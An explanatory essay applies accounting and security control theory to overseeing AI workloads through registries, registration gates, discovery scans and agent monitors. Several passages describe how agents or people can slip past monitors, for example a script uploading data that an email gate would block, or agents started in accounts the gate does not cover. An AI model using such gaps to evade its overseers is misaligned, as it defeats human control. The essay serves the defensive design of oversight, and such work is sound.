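# Preventive and Detective Controls, and How They Combine to Keep Track of Running AI Workloads

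## What preventive and detective controls are

Preventive and detective controls are the two basic kinds of safeguard in auditing and computer security. A preventive control is meant to stop an error or unauthorized action from occurring, and a detective control is meant to find one that has already occurred. Accountants were classifying safeguards this way by the early 1970s, as companies moved their books onto computers, and security engineers now organize much of their work similarly. More recently, the two kinds of control have also been applied to programs built on AI models. Organizations run a growing number of these programs, some of which operate for hours unattended. The people responsible for them need preventive controls to block unapproved programs and detective controls to find any that run anyway.

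Most of the terms are easier to grasp with money than with software. Suppose a small company pays its suppliers by bank transfer. A clerk receives the invoices, enters them in the ledger (the company's own record of money in and out) and prepares the transfers. A manager has to approve each transfer on the bank's website before the money moves, and people still call this approval a second signature. Early each month, a bookkeeper who has no part in paying suppliers does a bank reconciliation, comparing the ledger with the bank's statement. If money has gone where it should not have, the company tries to get it back.

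### Controls and control objectives

A control is a rule, procedure or mechanism meant to keep an organization's activity within what it has authorized. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) rulebook for federal agencies, describes controls as consisting of policies, which state what management expects, and procedures, the actions that carry them out. At the imaginary company, the policy is that two people approve every transfer, and the procedure is the manager logging in and checking the invoice.

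A control objective is the specific target against which someone judges whether a control works. This definition comes from *AS 2201*, the standard that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors, sets for audits of controls over financial reporting. The company's objective might be that no money leaves the account unless the company owes it and a manager has agreed to pay it.

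Vasarhelyi (1980) argued in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research* that the more narrowly a control focuses on one type of error, the more likely it is to be ineffective against others. He gave the example of batch totals, where staff add up a stack of transactions before and after entering them and check that the sums agree. Batch totals may catch a wrong amount or an entry in the wrong account, but they do nothing about two employees who are stealing together.

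Controls also fail in two ways, which PCAOB calls deficiencies in design and deficiencies in operation. A control is deficient in design if it is missing, or if it would miss its objective even when everyone followed it. For example, if the company requires a second signature only above $10,000, a thief can avoid the control by making repeated transfers of $9,000. A control is deficient in operation if it is well designed but not carried out properly, as when the manager approves forty transfers in a row without opening an invoice, or lacks the competence to judge what the invoices show. Asking the manager whether she checks the invoices provides only weak evidence that she does. PCAOB ranks inquiry lowest among an auditor's tests and does not accept it as sufficient by itself. The strongest test is for the auditor to repeat the check and compare the results.

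### The second signature, the reconciliation and the recovery

Paragraph .A8 of AS 2201 contains the definitions that American auditors work with. A preventive control aims to keep errors or fraud from happening where they could lead to a misstatement in the company's accounts. A detective control aims to find "errors or fraud that has already occurred" and that could do the same damage. PCAOB adds that effective control over financial reporting "often includes a combination" of the two. (Amendments to the standard take effect on December 15, 2026, but they concern other paragraphs.)

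Both definitions classify a control by its purpose, so a second signature that fails to stop a forged invoice is still a preventive control. PCAOB writes "often" rather than "always", and it does not require one control of each kind for every risk. Auditors choose which controls to test by whether they address the risk, alone or together, regardless of label. The definitions cover only misstatements in financial accounts, since those are the board's business. To apply them to computer systems, "errors or fraud" has to be widened to include any action that the organization has not authorized.

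The second signature puts a pause between preparing a payment and making it. The clerk sets up the transfer and the bank holds it. The manager compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, then releases the transfer or rejects it. This is more than a formality because the manager is a different person from the clerk. Stringer, a partner at the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, pointed out in *Conceptual Aspects of Internal Control Evaluation* (1970) that anyone who keeps records or has custody of assets can cause an error or commit a fraud. A company can hardly run without such people, so control depends largely on having someone else check their work, which denies them the chance to conceal what they have done.

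The reasoning applies with more force to the reconciliation. Suppose that on March 3, $9,000 leaves the account by direct debit, an arrangement in which the payee draws the money, and that this bank does not send direct debits to the manager for a second signature. On April 2 the bookkeeper compares the bank's statement with the ledger. Most of the entries match. A few differ for innocent reasons, such as a bank fee that the clerk has not yet entered, or a transfer that the company recorded on March 31 and the bank recorded a day later. The $9,000 has no entry in the ledger and no explanation, so the bookkeeper finds it thirty days after it left. If the clerk had arranged the direct debit and also done the reconciliation, he could have explained it away.

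Reconciliation means comparing two independently made records and explaining every difference. Stringer noted that a disagreement between the assets and the records is evidence of unrecorded transactions, but that agreement does not prove that every transaction was recorded. If a cashier pockets a customer's banknotes before writing anything down, the cash in the drawer will still match the book. Reconciliation also fails if the clerk forges an invoice and the manager approves it, because the payment appears in the ledger and on the statement for the same amount and the bookkeeper ticks it off. Finding that payment takes a different detective control, such as what GAO calls a recovery audit, in which someone reviews past payments to identify overpayments and reclaim them.

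A month with no surprises is therefore poor evidence that the second signature is working. Similarly, the PCAOB does not allow auditors to infer that a control is effective from finding no misstatements in the accounts; they have to test the control itself.

A corrective control repairs or ends a problem that a detective control has found. Once the company finds that the $9,000 is missing, it asks the bank to reverse the debit, cancels the arrangement, and writes to the payee demanding repayment. GAO distinguishes correcting the event from correcting the weakness in the process that let it happen. A sensible company would do both, in this case by having the bank block new direct debits until the manager approves them. GAO also says that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how promptly corrective action follows, so a reconciliation that finds the missing money in April is much less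 useful if nobody calls the bank until July.

The remaining term, compensating control, means a control that limits the damage from another control's weakness. It can be preventive or detective. Suppose the manager is away for August and the clerk has to release payments alone. The company could have the bank cap transfers at $2,000 a day, which is preventive, or the owner could read every line of the bank statement each Friday, which is detective. Small organizations often need compensating controls because they may have too few people to separate duties properly. Under PCAOB standards, an auditor can give credit for a compensating control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could matter. An owner who only glances at the month's total of $400,000 would not notice an extra $9,000, so that review would not qualify.

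### How the distinction developed

Auditors used both kinds of control well before they settled on names for them. In September 1970, Stringer presented a definition of accounting control to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It required reasonable assurance that staff carry out transactions only as management has authorized, that they record them properly, and that someone compares the records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals. A second signature helps meet the authorization requirement, and a bank reconciliation helps meet the comparison requirement. Stringer's main distinction, however, was between administrative controls, which concern how management decides on transactions, and accounting controls, which concern what happens afterwards. He specified reasonable rather than absolute assurance because controls cost money and their benefit has to justify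 the cost.

The terms "preventive controls" and "detective controls" appear in Touche Ross' *Computer Controls and Audit, Management Summary Edition* (1973), a condensed version of a manual that the accounting firm first issued in 1972. The firm wrote the manual because of computers. In a paper office, several departments kept their own copies of the same data, and people who handled the figures daily tended to notice when one looked wrong. Computer systems removed the duplicate copies. The person who typed in a figure might never use it, and the people who did use it saw it only in output from a distant machine. One entry could also set off a chain of transactions. The approval was built into the program in advance, whereas a manager would once have signed for each transaction.

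Touche Ross held that it was "neither practical nor feasible" to keep every error out of an information system, and that both preventive and detective controls were therefore necessary. The firm defined preventive controls as those that stop errors or unauthorized transactions from occurring, so the term covers more than bookkeeping mistakes. Detective controls served not only to detect errors but also to locate their causes, help correct them, and identify where better training, a change to the system or a new preventive control would reduce future errors.

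Over the next few years, several authors classified controls differently, and Vasarhelyi surveyed their schemes in 1980. In 1975, the accounting researcher Barry Cushing divided controls into structural, feedforward and feedback controls. The last two terms come from control engineering, where a feedback device measures a result and reacts to it, as a thermostat does, while a feedforward device reacts to a disturbance before it changes the result. Feedforward is therefore close to prevention, and feedback covers roughly what auditors mean by detection and correction combined. Structural controls have no obvious counterpart in the other schemes, though the name suggests standing arrangements such as who does which job.

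In 1976 William Mair, Donald Wood and Keagle Davis published a book that divided controls into preventive, detective and corrective. The preface to the Touche Ross summary credits the same three men with preparing the firm's manual, so they had earlier counted help with correction as one of the tasks of detection and now made correction a separate class. In 1978 Arthur Andersen, another large accounting firm, went back to two classes, preventive and detective.

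The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 had obliged American companies to maintain internal accounting controls, and Vasarhelyi wanted to run experiments measuring how well such controls worked. Even a simple description of a control, by business cycle, objective, department, procedure and type of irregularity, allowed 18,000 combinations, which was too many to study one at a time. He therefore proposed a different scheme with eight classes, including authorizations, access controls and after-the-fact audits. While reviewing earlier schemes, he also defined the three familiar kinds of control by their effect on errors. Prevention makes an error less probable, detection lowers the frequency of errors actually present, and correction changes the probability distribution of the differences between the actual state of things and what the books record.

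In the payments example, the second signature makes the next transfer less likely to be wrong, the reconciliation reduces the number of wrong transfers that remain in the accounts, and recovery reduces the $9,000 gap to whatever the payee fails to return. Vasarhelyi's definition of detection is slightly odd, since finding an error does not by itself remove it. Errors become less frequent only if somebody acts on the finding, so the definition includes some correction.

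That ambiguity remains. GAO now defines a preventive control activity as one that avoids an unintended event before it occurs, and a detective one as one that discovers "and timely" corrects the event afterwards. This is close to Touche Ross's position in 1973. There is also some dispute about where prevention ends and detection begins. GAO's 2025 revision of its standards, effective from fiscal year 2026, puts more emphasis on preventive controls. For computer systems, there is a good case for treating correction separately, as Mair, Wood and Davis do. The team that discovers a suspicious program may have no authority to switch it off, and a company can be good at finding such programs but slow to act on them.

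### From audit to security

Touche Ross's control objectives for computer systems included preventing and detecting misuse of equipment and data, which could also describe a security department's job today. The modern counterpart is version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024). It groups the outcomes that an organization should aim for into six Functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

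Protect covers safeguards that prevent harmful events or reduce their likelihood and impact, such as access control, staff training and secure machine configuration. Detect covers promptly finding and analyzing signs that an attack or compromise may be under way. Respond covers containing an incident, and Recover covers restoring what it damaged. In auditing terms, Protect contains preventive controls, Detect contains detective controls, and Respond and Recover contain corrective controls. Govern (setting policy and responsibilities) and Identify (knowing what the organization has and what threatens it) support all of these.

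The match is inexact in places. NIST puts backups under Protect, although a backup doesn't prevent attacks and is useful only during recovery. It also puts log-keeping there, although logs are mostly used for detection. NIST's categories describe results that an organization wants, so one control can contribute to several of them. NIST also says that Protect and Detect should both go on continuously, rather than as stages completed in order, while the means to respond and recover stand ready.

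Three of the framework's detailed outcomes apply directly to running software. The organization maintains inventories of the software, services and systems it manages (Identify), prevents the installation and execution of unauthorized software (Protect), and monitors hardware, software and runtime environments for anything potentially harmful (Detect). NIST states that the framework applies to AI systems as well as other technology. Read literally, however, the inventory outcome covers only systems "managed by the organization", so it leaves out a program that an employee started privately and nobody manages, even though a security team would want to know about it.

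### AI workloads and the list of what is running

An AI workload is any running task, scheduled job or deployed agent that uses an AI model. An agent is a program in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions. A registry is the authoritative list of AI workloads allowed to run, with an owner and a stated purpose for each. A registration gate is a preventive control, like the second signature, that stops any AI workload from starting if it is not in the registry. A discovery scan is a detective control that searches systems for running AI workloads, whether or not the registry lists them. Comparing the scan results with the registry is a form of reconciliation, and a running workload with no entry in the registry is like the $9,000 with no entry in the ledger.

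The list matters most when a company has to stop workloads. Suppose the supplier of a model warns of a serious fault, and a company decides to shut down everything that uses the model until it is repaired. The operators shut down the 140 such workloads in the registry and believe they have finished. But an analyst's scheduled job also uses the model, and it keeps running because it is missing from the registry. The analyst started it months earlier in a cloud account that the company's engineers do not know about.

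Even for the 140 workloads that the operators can see, a list of names would not be enough. Halting an agent halfway through a batch of supplier payments could leave some suppliers paid twice and others not at all. Before the operators stop a workload, they need to know what it is doing and whom to call if that is unclear, so the registry holds a purpose and an owner for every entry.

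## Where the line between preventing and detecting falls

Suppose an analyst starts an agent on a Monday to summarize customer complaints, without entering it in the company's registry. The analyst sets it to send its first batch of complaints, with names and addresses, to an outside service the following Monday. On Wednesday a discovery scan finds the agent, and an engineer halts it that afternoon. The scan is a detective control with respect to the launch, which happened two days earlier. Together with the engineer's action, it also prevents the leak, which was due five days later.

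A control is therefore preventive or detective only relative to a particular event, and people who disagree about how to classify one often have different events in mind. Even the PCAOB's definitions refer to two events, the error or fraud itself and the misstatement it could cause in the company's accounts. The bookkeeper's reconciliation comes after the wrongful payment but before the company publishes its accounts.

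*Types of Internal Controls*, a training article on controls against fraud, lists mandatory reconciliations as preventive controls, along with passwords and segregation of duties. This classification is defensible if the aim is to prevent false accounts rather than a false payment, though it seems mistaken under the PCAOB's definitions. The article also says a detective control should find fraud before it grows large enough to distort the financial statements.

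### Three questions that settle most cases

To classify a control, it is usually enough to ask which event is being considered, whether the control acts before or after that event, and whether it can block the event or only report it.

The event has to be specific enough to happen at a definite time. "Misuse of AI" is too vague. "An unregistered agent starts", "the agent reads the customer table" and "customer data leaves the company" are three events, and one control can come after the first and before the others. The control objective usually names the event. If the objective is that no unregistered agent starts, even a perfect scan cannot meet it, because it looks for agents that have already started. A daily scan could meet the objective that no unregistered agent runs for more than a day, provided the scan misses nothing and someone immediately halts whatever it finds.

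Whether a control is preventive or detective depends on when it acts and what it can do. A preventive control acts before the event and can refuse it. A detective control acts after the event and reports it, while a corrective control acts afterwards to end or repair the damage. A control that acts beforehand but can only report is a warning, which prevents something only if a person or another program receives it in time and has the authority to step in. With respect to the leak, Wednesday's scan was a warning. It recorded the agent accurately, but without the engineer, the agent would still have sent out the addresses of the company's customers.

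### Monitors and cameras

Suppose a bank's software checks each transfer for fraud when it is submitted, and holds suspicious ones until somebody has reviewed them. If a clerk tries to steal money, the software is a detective control on the attempt, because he has already submitted the transfer, and a preventive control on the loss, because it can stop the money from moving. Bank staff would probably call it a monitor, though that name suggests only detection. If the clerk splits $9,000 into nine equal transfers and the software recognizes the pattern at the fourth, the first three have already gone through, so it detects the loss of $3,000 and prevents the loss of $6,000.

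A similar mixture appears in ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of 93 information security controls that tags each one as preventive, detective, corrective or some combination. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the current edition unchanged as *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). The catalogue tags one control, data leakage prevention, as both preventive and detective. It covers tools that detect when someone uploads or emails sensitive information and tools that block the transfer. A company that turns on only the alerts in such a tool has only the detective part.

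A security camera over a stockroom door records a theft but cannot block the thief, so it is part of a detective control if someone watches the recording. It can also prevent a theft, because a thief who notices the camera may walk away. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, lists deterring, detecting and investigating unauthorized access as purposes of video surveillance in its catalogue of defensive techniques.

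*Types of Internal Controls* treats deterrent controls, which discourage a person from acting, as a separate class from preventive controls, which block the action. The distinction is useful, but the article applies it inconsistently. Its examples of deterrents include locks, fences and mantraps (small rooms with two doors that hold a visitor between them), all of which physically block people. The PCAOB defines preventive controls by their purpose, so a camera installed to scare off thieves counts as preventive. It is less dependable than a lock, however, because a thief can choose to ignore it.

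Deterrence has no effect on people who do not expect to be caught, or who do not know they are breaking a rule. An analyst who has never heard of the registry will not worry about the scan. There is also nobody to deter when a scheduled job restarts itself from an old script.

Deterrence also requires some publicity, while detection often benefits from secrecy. The training article recommends telling employees that detective controls exist but restricting knowledge of their design. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that disclosing the design of monitoring systems can help someone break in undetected. A company could similarly announce that it scans for unregistered agents without publishing a list of the systems the scan cannot reach.

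### Segregation of duties

Segregation of duties means giving conflicting tasks to different people. The Bureau of Indian Standards text tags it as preventive only. That is right for separating the clerk from the manager, who can reject a transfer. The bookkeeper, however, cannot refuse a payment that left three weeks ago, so separating the clerk from the bookkeeper serves to make a detective control trustworthy. One could still call this separation preventive by treating concealment as the event to be prevented, but a reader who saw only the tag would not guess that.

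How a company enforces the separation also matters. The standard says that a single person should not be able to change both a development system (where programmers write and try out software) and a production system (which does the real work) without prior review and approval. It suggests either dividing the access rights, in which case the computer blocks the second change, or setting a rule and monitoring whether people follow it, in which case the change goes through and someone may notice later. Both would appear on a list of controls as separation of development from production. The catalogue tags the whole item as preventive, although monitoring detects breaches of the rule without blocking them.

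For organizations too small to separate duties, the standard recommends considering monitoring, audit trails and supervision by management. The first two of these compensating controls are mostly detective. A small company that uses them accepts that one person can complete a wrongful payment and relies on discovering it afterward, which is not the same protection as separating duties.

### Checks before deployment

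Engineers often describe the servers and storage they want in a text file and have a tool build them from it. *Control behavior and guidance*, part of the documentation for a service from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) that governs many cloud accounts together, divides controls into preventive, detective and "proactive". The first two terms have roughly their usual meanings. A proactive control checks a resource described in the file before the tool builds it, and the tool does not build a resource that fails.

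If the event is the creation of the resource, the proactive control is preventive, because it acts beforehand and can refuse. AWS's *Proactive controls* describes the purpose as preventing the creation of noncompliant resources. The control is also detective if the event is the engineer's mistake in the file, but few people would care about a mistake that went no further. The separate name is still useful because these checks have limited coverage. They apply only to resources that engineers build through CloudFormation, AWS's tool for working from such files, so they do not examine a storage folder that somebody creates by hand.

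In AWS's example, a check before deployment prevents people from creating publicly accessible storage folders through CloudFormation. It does not by itself stop a private folder from becoming public later, when someone changes a setting. AWS's reasoning that "there is no detection event that requires response or remediation", because resources comply before deployment, is therefore true only at the moment of creation. AWS accordingly recommends the check as a further layer on top of a detective control that reports public folders and a responsive control that fixes them.

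### Gates that only report and logs that nobody reads

A registration gate in report-only mode is a detective control with respect to the launch, even though it acts a fraction of a second before the agent starts. Many gates run in this mode while a company is introducing them. The gate receives each request to start an agent, looks the agent up in the registry and makes a record if the agent is missing, but it cannot refuse the request. By the time anyone reads the record, the agent is running.

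This gate may differ from a preventive one by a single setting. If a company lists its controls by product name, both will appear as a registration gate, and an executive reading the list will reasonably assume that unregistered agents cannot start. AWS avoids this problem for its own preventive controls by giving them only two statuses, enforced and not enabled. Anyone who keeps a list of controls should record whether each gate is enforcing and check again after the system changes.

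A log that nobody reads does even less, because no one learns what it recorded. The Bureau of Indian Standards text tags logging as detective, but the control it describes includes analyzing logs as well as producing, storing and protecting them. A company that only stores its logs has carried out part of the control. In the PCAOB's terms, the control is deficient in design if nobody is assigned to read the log, and deficient in operation if the person assigned doesn't read it. An expert answering a question on AWS re:Post, the provider's question-and-answer site, says that detective controls in general are of little value if no one monitors them and responds.

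An unread log still has some use. The standard's purposes for logging include generating evidence and supporting investigations, and an investigator who opens the log in September may be able to establish what an agent did in June, provided that the people whose actions it records can't delete the entries. But whatever prompted the investigation, perhaps a customer's complaint, was the actual means of detection.

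### How auditors and standards handle the ambiguity

The PCAOB largely avoids the problem by having auditors choose which controls to test according to the risk. Paragraph .41 of AS 2201 lists "preventive control" and "detective control" among the labels that should not decide that choice. An auditor can therefore consider whether a false payment could get past the bank's monitor and into the accounts without first classifying the monitor as preventive or detective.

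Under the preceding paragraph of the standard, several controls may address one risk, and one control may address several risks. An auditor concerned about payments missing from the ledger might find that the reconciliation covers the risk and leave the second signature untested. That is sensible for the PCAOB's purpose, which is reliable accounts, but the company's owner also wants the $9,000, which correcting the ledger does not recover.

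Under AS 2201, which covers only financial reporting, auditors can skip testing redundant controls unless redundancy is itself a control objective. By the same reasoning, if a company runs both a gate and a scan on its AI workloads because it expects each to miss things, redundancy is an objective, and testing should cover both even if the gate performs well.

ISO/IEC 27002 keeps the labels but makes them flexible. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, control type is one of five attributes that readers can use to sort and filter the catalogue. Another attribute is whether a control protects confidentiality, integrity or availability. A control can have several values for one attribute. Of the 93 controls, 15 have more than one type, and protection against malware has all three. An organization can also ignore the attributes, change their values or add its own attributes.

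A preventive control is intended to prevent an "information security incident", a detective control acts when one occurs, and a corrective control acts after it. An incident is one or more related events that can harm the organization's assets or compromise its operations. Whether an unregistered agent that has not yet touched any data meets this definition is debatable. One security team could count the launch as an incident because the agent could do harm, while another could wait until the agent opens a file it should not. The two teams would then classify the same scan differently. The standard accepts such differences between organizations.

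Some of the tags are easier to understand when it is clear which incident they refer to. Learning from incidents can begin only after an incident, but it is tagged preventive because it is meant to prevent the next one. The disciplinary process is tagged both preventive and corrective, presumably because it deals with one violation and discourages others.

Schellman's *What are the Attributes in ISO 27002?* (2022), an explanation by a firm that certifies companies against ISO standards, defines the three types by whether a control acts before, when or after a "threat" occurs. The standard uses an incident as the reference point instead, a difference Schellman doesn't mention. The standard defines a threat as a potential cause of an incident, so a threat can exist well before an incident occurs. For example, a filter might remove a phishing email from employees' inboxes before anyone opens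 it. The filter acts when the threat occurs but before any incident, so it is detective under Schellman's definition but preventive under the standard's.

Many entries in the catalogue also bundle several controls together. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27002* (2026), a commentary by an information security publisher, estimates that the 93 entries contain or imply hundreds of more detailed controls, and it calls some of the classification arbitrary. The entry closest to a registry of AI workloads, on keeping an inventory of information and other assets, is classified only as preventive, but it offers two ways to keep the inventory accurate. One is to update the inventory automatically whenever someone installs, changes or removes an asset, which resembles a registration gate. The other is to regularly check the assets that the organization has identified against the inventory, which is a reconciliation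 and therefore a detective control for anything missing from the inventory.

The standard's annex suggests that organizations could add events as an attribute, and it gives nine examples, including fraud, hacking, disclosure, and the loss or theft of a mobile device. This would help, but the organization would have to pair each event with its type. If a scan has the events "launch" and "disclosure" in one list and the types "preventive" and "detective" in another, a reader cannot tell which type belongs to which event.

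### Whether to replace the labels

OCEG, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on governance, risk and compliance, argues in *A Modern Proposal* that the traditional three types of control are too narrow because they deal only with errors and irregularities. It proposes calling controls proactive, detective and responsive instead. Proactive controls would encourage desirable conduct as well as prevent undesirable conduct. Detective controls would measure progress toward objectives and identify events that are likely to occur as well as those that already have. Responsive controls would include rewarding good conduct, disciplining bad conduct and fixing weaknesses.

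OCEG is right that one control can serve several purposes, and that controls should be layered so that high-risk areas do not depend on a single one. But its new names do not make the hard cases easier to classify. OCEG would call a check that flags a faulty configuration file before deployment detective, because it identifies something likely to occur, while AWS would call it proactive if it could also block the deployment. OCEG also lists deterrence under responsive controls, although a camera deters thieves before they do anything. OCEG says that arguing over vocabulary is probably a waste of time.

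The argument for keeping the traditional labels is that they show when a design lacks either prevention or detection. Schellman recommends using the type attribute to check whether an organization's controls are balanced, and in particular whether it can adequately detect events as well as prevent incidents. This check is worthwhile because 83 of the catalogue's 93 controls are tagged as preventive and only 13 as detective, so a company could adopt most of the list and still have little that would find an intruder.

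The check works best when applied to one event at a time. Suppose a company has a written policy on AI agents, a training course, an approval form and a registration gate that blocks unregistered agents. For the event "an unregistered agent starts", all four are purely preventive, so the company has no planned way to find an agent that someone starts on a system the gate does not cover.

OCEG's scheme also has a detective class, so it could expose the same gap. But its broader definition makes it easier to appear to have filled the gap. A monthly count of registered agents would qualify as detective because it measures progress toward the objective of registering every agent, but it would not find any agent missing from the registry.

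## Why prevention alone is not enough

A company that relies only on preventive controls needs them to stop every unauthorized action, because it has no planned way of finding the ones that get through. Some do get through, because designers may overlook a route around a control, people with authority may override it or collude to defeat it, and conditions may change until it no longer fits. Often none of this appears in the control's own records. The case for adding a detective control rests on these four premises, each of which is open to objection.

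### Routes the designers overlooked

A preventive control can stop only the actions that go through it. For example, the bank never asked the manager to approve the $9,000 direct debit, so the requirement for a second signature could not stop it.

An ordinary employee may take such a route without knowing that it avoids a control, while an attacker will look for such routes. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, part of a report for the US Air Force, described how an attacker with limited access to a computer could probe it by entering commands out of sequence, supplying nonsensical values or interrupting it unexpectedly. The attacker hoped to find a flaw that would make the machine release classified data in a way its designers had not anticipated.

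AI agents make prevention even harder because they can do the same thing in many ways. *Tether* (2026), a paper about monitoring agents that run terminal commands, points out that existing monitors assume an agent's actions are structured requests with a known meaning and an explicit target. Terminal commands often don't fit that description. A gate that stops an agent from emailing the customer table might still let it run a script that uploads the same table, since the command to run the script need not mention customers.

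Data on workplace fraud provide some evidence that gaps of this kind matter. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories of people defrauding their own employers. PBMares, an accounting firm, reports that a simple lack of controls accounted for 33% of them. That figure probably includes gaps that the employer knew about and left open, so it overstates how often designers overlook something. ACFE's *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that 80% of the victims changed their anti-fraud controls after the fraud. Many of them presumably learned about the gap through the fraud.

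However, designers do not need to list every route if they can close all but one. The imaginary company could tell its bank to refuse all outgoing payments except transfers the manager has approved. Then nobody would have to think of direct debits, or any new kind of payment the bank introduces later.

### When every route passes one point

In the first volume of the Air Force report *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) recommended building computers on this principle. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and many of them could write their own programs for it. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks a list of what a program's user is allowed to do every time the program tries to use data, a device or another program. The list can be a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and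 permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must always be invoked. If the computer skips the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything.
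- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The second volume equates this with being able to prove that it is correct.

A mechanism that met all three requirements would largely solve the problem of overlooked routes. Its designers would not have to guess how an attacker might try to reach a file, because every attempt would go through the same check.

No commercial system of the time qualified. Anderson's main example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system for essential functions such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran without that restriction. The check was therefore not always invoked. The operating system itself didn't qualify as the checking mechanism either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions,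 far too many to verify, and several teams had shown that it wasn't tamper-proof by breaking into it.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It proves that the actions a monitor lets through will obey a given set of rules, whatever the AI model proposes. The proof assumes that every action reaches the monitor and that the software correctly identifies each action. GCOS III and the terminal commands cause problems for these assumptions.

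*Stop Means Stop* (2026), which presents a gate called SoundGate, also does not prove that every action reaches the gate, but it describes a practical way to enforce this. The operating system's kernel blocks all network connections from an agent's tools except those to the gate. When the researchers tried other destinations, the connections failed. The protection covers only tools placed in the restricted group and channels included in the design. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a similar approach for cloud systems, where every route for changing the infrastructure rejects credentials that did not come from a central broker.

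Designs like these can almost completely prevent a narrow event on a system that the company controls, such as "a tool in this group connects to an outside address". The objective "no unregistered agent runs" is much wider. To meet it the same way, a company would have to put the gate in front of every machine and account where an agent could run, including those its engineers do not know about. Anderson's model also assumed that the hardware worked, that guards and locks protected the equipment, and that the computer identified its users correctly, so a reference monitor will not stop a person who logs in with someone else's password.

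A gate that intercepts every action still has to decide which ones to allow. *Kairos* (2026), a paper about another monitor for agents, argues that a gate limited to an immediate yes or no must err towards either blocking legitimate work or allowing attacks. Whether an action is authorized often depends on what the user intended and on where the agent's information came from, which the monitor can only estimate. Its monitor therefore holds actions back and decides on them later, before they take effect. A registration gate has a simpler check to make, whether an agent is in the registry, but that check cannot establish whether the agent should have been registered.

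### Override and collusion

Whoever decides what goes into the registry can misuse that power, as can whoever approves payments. AS 2201 says in a note to paragraph .A5 that "collusion or improper management override" can circumvent a company's controls over financial reporting. In management override, a senior person sets aside a control that binds everyone else, as when the company's owner tells the bank to release a transfer without the second signature. In collusion, two or more people work together to get around a control, as when the clerk submits a forged invoice and the manager knowingly approves it. According to the PCAOB, a company can build in safeguards that reduce these risks but do not eliminate them.

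The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) publishes a framework for internal control, and GAO tries to keep its own standards consistent with it. COSO says override is often used to commit fraud. Segregation of duties helps because one person can no longer complete the fraud alone, but both COSO and GAO say it cannot absolutely prevent fraud.

According to PBMares, override of existing controls accounted for 19% of fraud cases in ACFE's study, and a lack of management review for another 18%. The median loss was $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did. This may be because people who work together can get past checks that would have stopped any of them individually, or because larger schemes need more people. The study includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so it may underrepresent successful colluders.

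Preventive controls can fail even when their code is correct, because they rely on people. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system for authorizing agents' actions whose core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The system checks that a reviewer's approval exists and that nobody uses it twice, but it cannot check whether the reviewer judged correctly. Similarly, an engineer who registers a friend's agent under a false purpose would get it past a registration gate even if the gate's code were perfect.

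Override and collusion can defeat detective controls too, so this premise supports them less than it may seem to. The PCAOB's note is about internal control as a whole. An owner who can waive the second signature can also tell the bookkeeper to ignore a difference in the reconciliation. Even without that instruction, the reconciliation would miss a forged invoice that the manager had approved.

A detective control therefore helps against insiders only if it involves someone outside their scheme or a record they cannot change. An outside reviewer who asked the supplier whether it had delivered anything might well discover the forged invoice. The PCAOB has auditors evaluate controls aimed specifically at override, such as those over late or unusual accounting entries, and suggests that a smaller company might rely on closer oversight by its audit committee. COSO gives the example of a salesperson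 who can change the price list. Staff unconnected with sales can periodically review those changes. Similarly, for AI workloads, an engineer who can turn off the registration gate should not also run the discovery scan.

### Changing conditions

A control that works well when a company introduces it may work badly three years later. COSO's guidance on monitoring (2009) states that "unmonitored controls tend to deteriorate over time". Hamilton (2008), summarizing COSO's reasoning, gives two possible causes. The risks may change while the control stays the same, or the control may start to operate differently and no longer manage the existing risks.

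Both changes could affect the second signature. If the bank starts offering instant payments through a phone app without requiring a second approval there, the risks have changed. If a busy manager gives her password to the clerk, the operation has changed, because one person can now do both jobs. Nobody decides to weaken the control in either case, and the written procedure stays the same.

Emergencies can leave too little time to design preventive controls. GAO tells agencies to consider whether this will happen when they urgently need to deliver a new service. If it will, they can make detective controls stronger or carry them out more often. For example, an agency that has to send out disaster relief within a week may be able to check some applications only after it has paid the applicants.

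A software gate can fail too, even though it avoids the problems of busy staff and shared passwords. GAO says automated controls tend to be more reliable, and the PCAOB generally considers them lower in risk if the company's general controls over its technology are effective. Those general controls include controls over who can change the software. A gate can also lose coverage without any change to its code. If a company starts 50 agents a month through the gate, then opens a second cloud account where another 50 a month start without passing through it, the gate works as well as before but covers only half of the new agents.

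Controls would not decay if organizations updated them perfectly whenever something changed. GAO requires roughly this of federal agencies, which have to assess a significant change and revise their controls before they carry out a new program. However, GAO acknowledges that agencies often overlook change or deal with it too late. An agency also has to find out that a change has occurred. If somebody opens a new account without telling anyone, finding it is a task for a detective control.

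### Failures that leave no record

Suppose a registration gate refused 30 unregistered agents in June. The gate kept those 30 from starting, but its log doesn't show how many other unregistered agents started. If the gate refuses R unregistered agents in a month and misses M, it stops a share of R/(R + M), but the log contains only R. The June log would be the same if the gate had missed no agents or if it had missed 270, in which case it stopped only one in ten.

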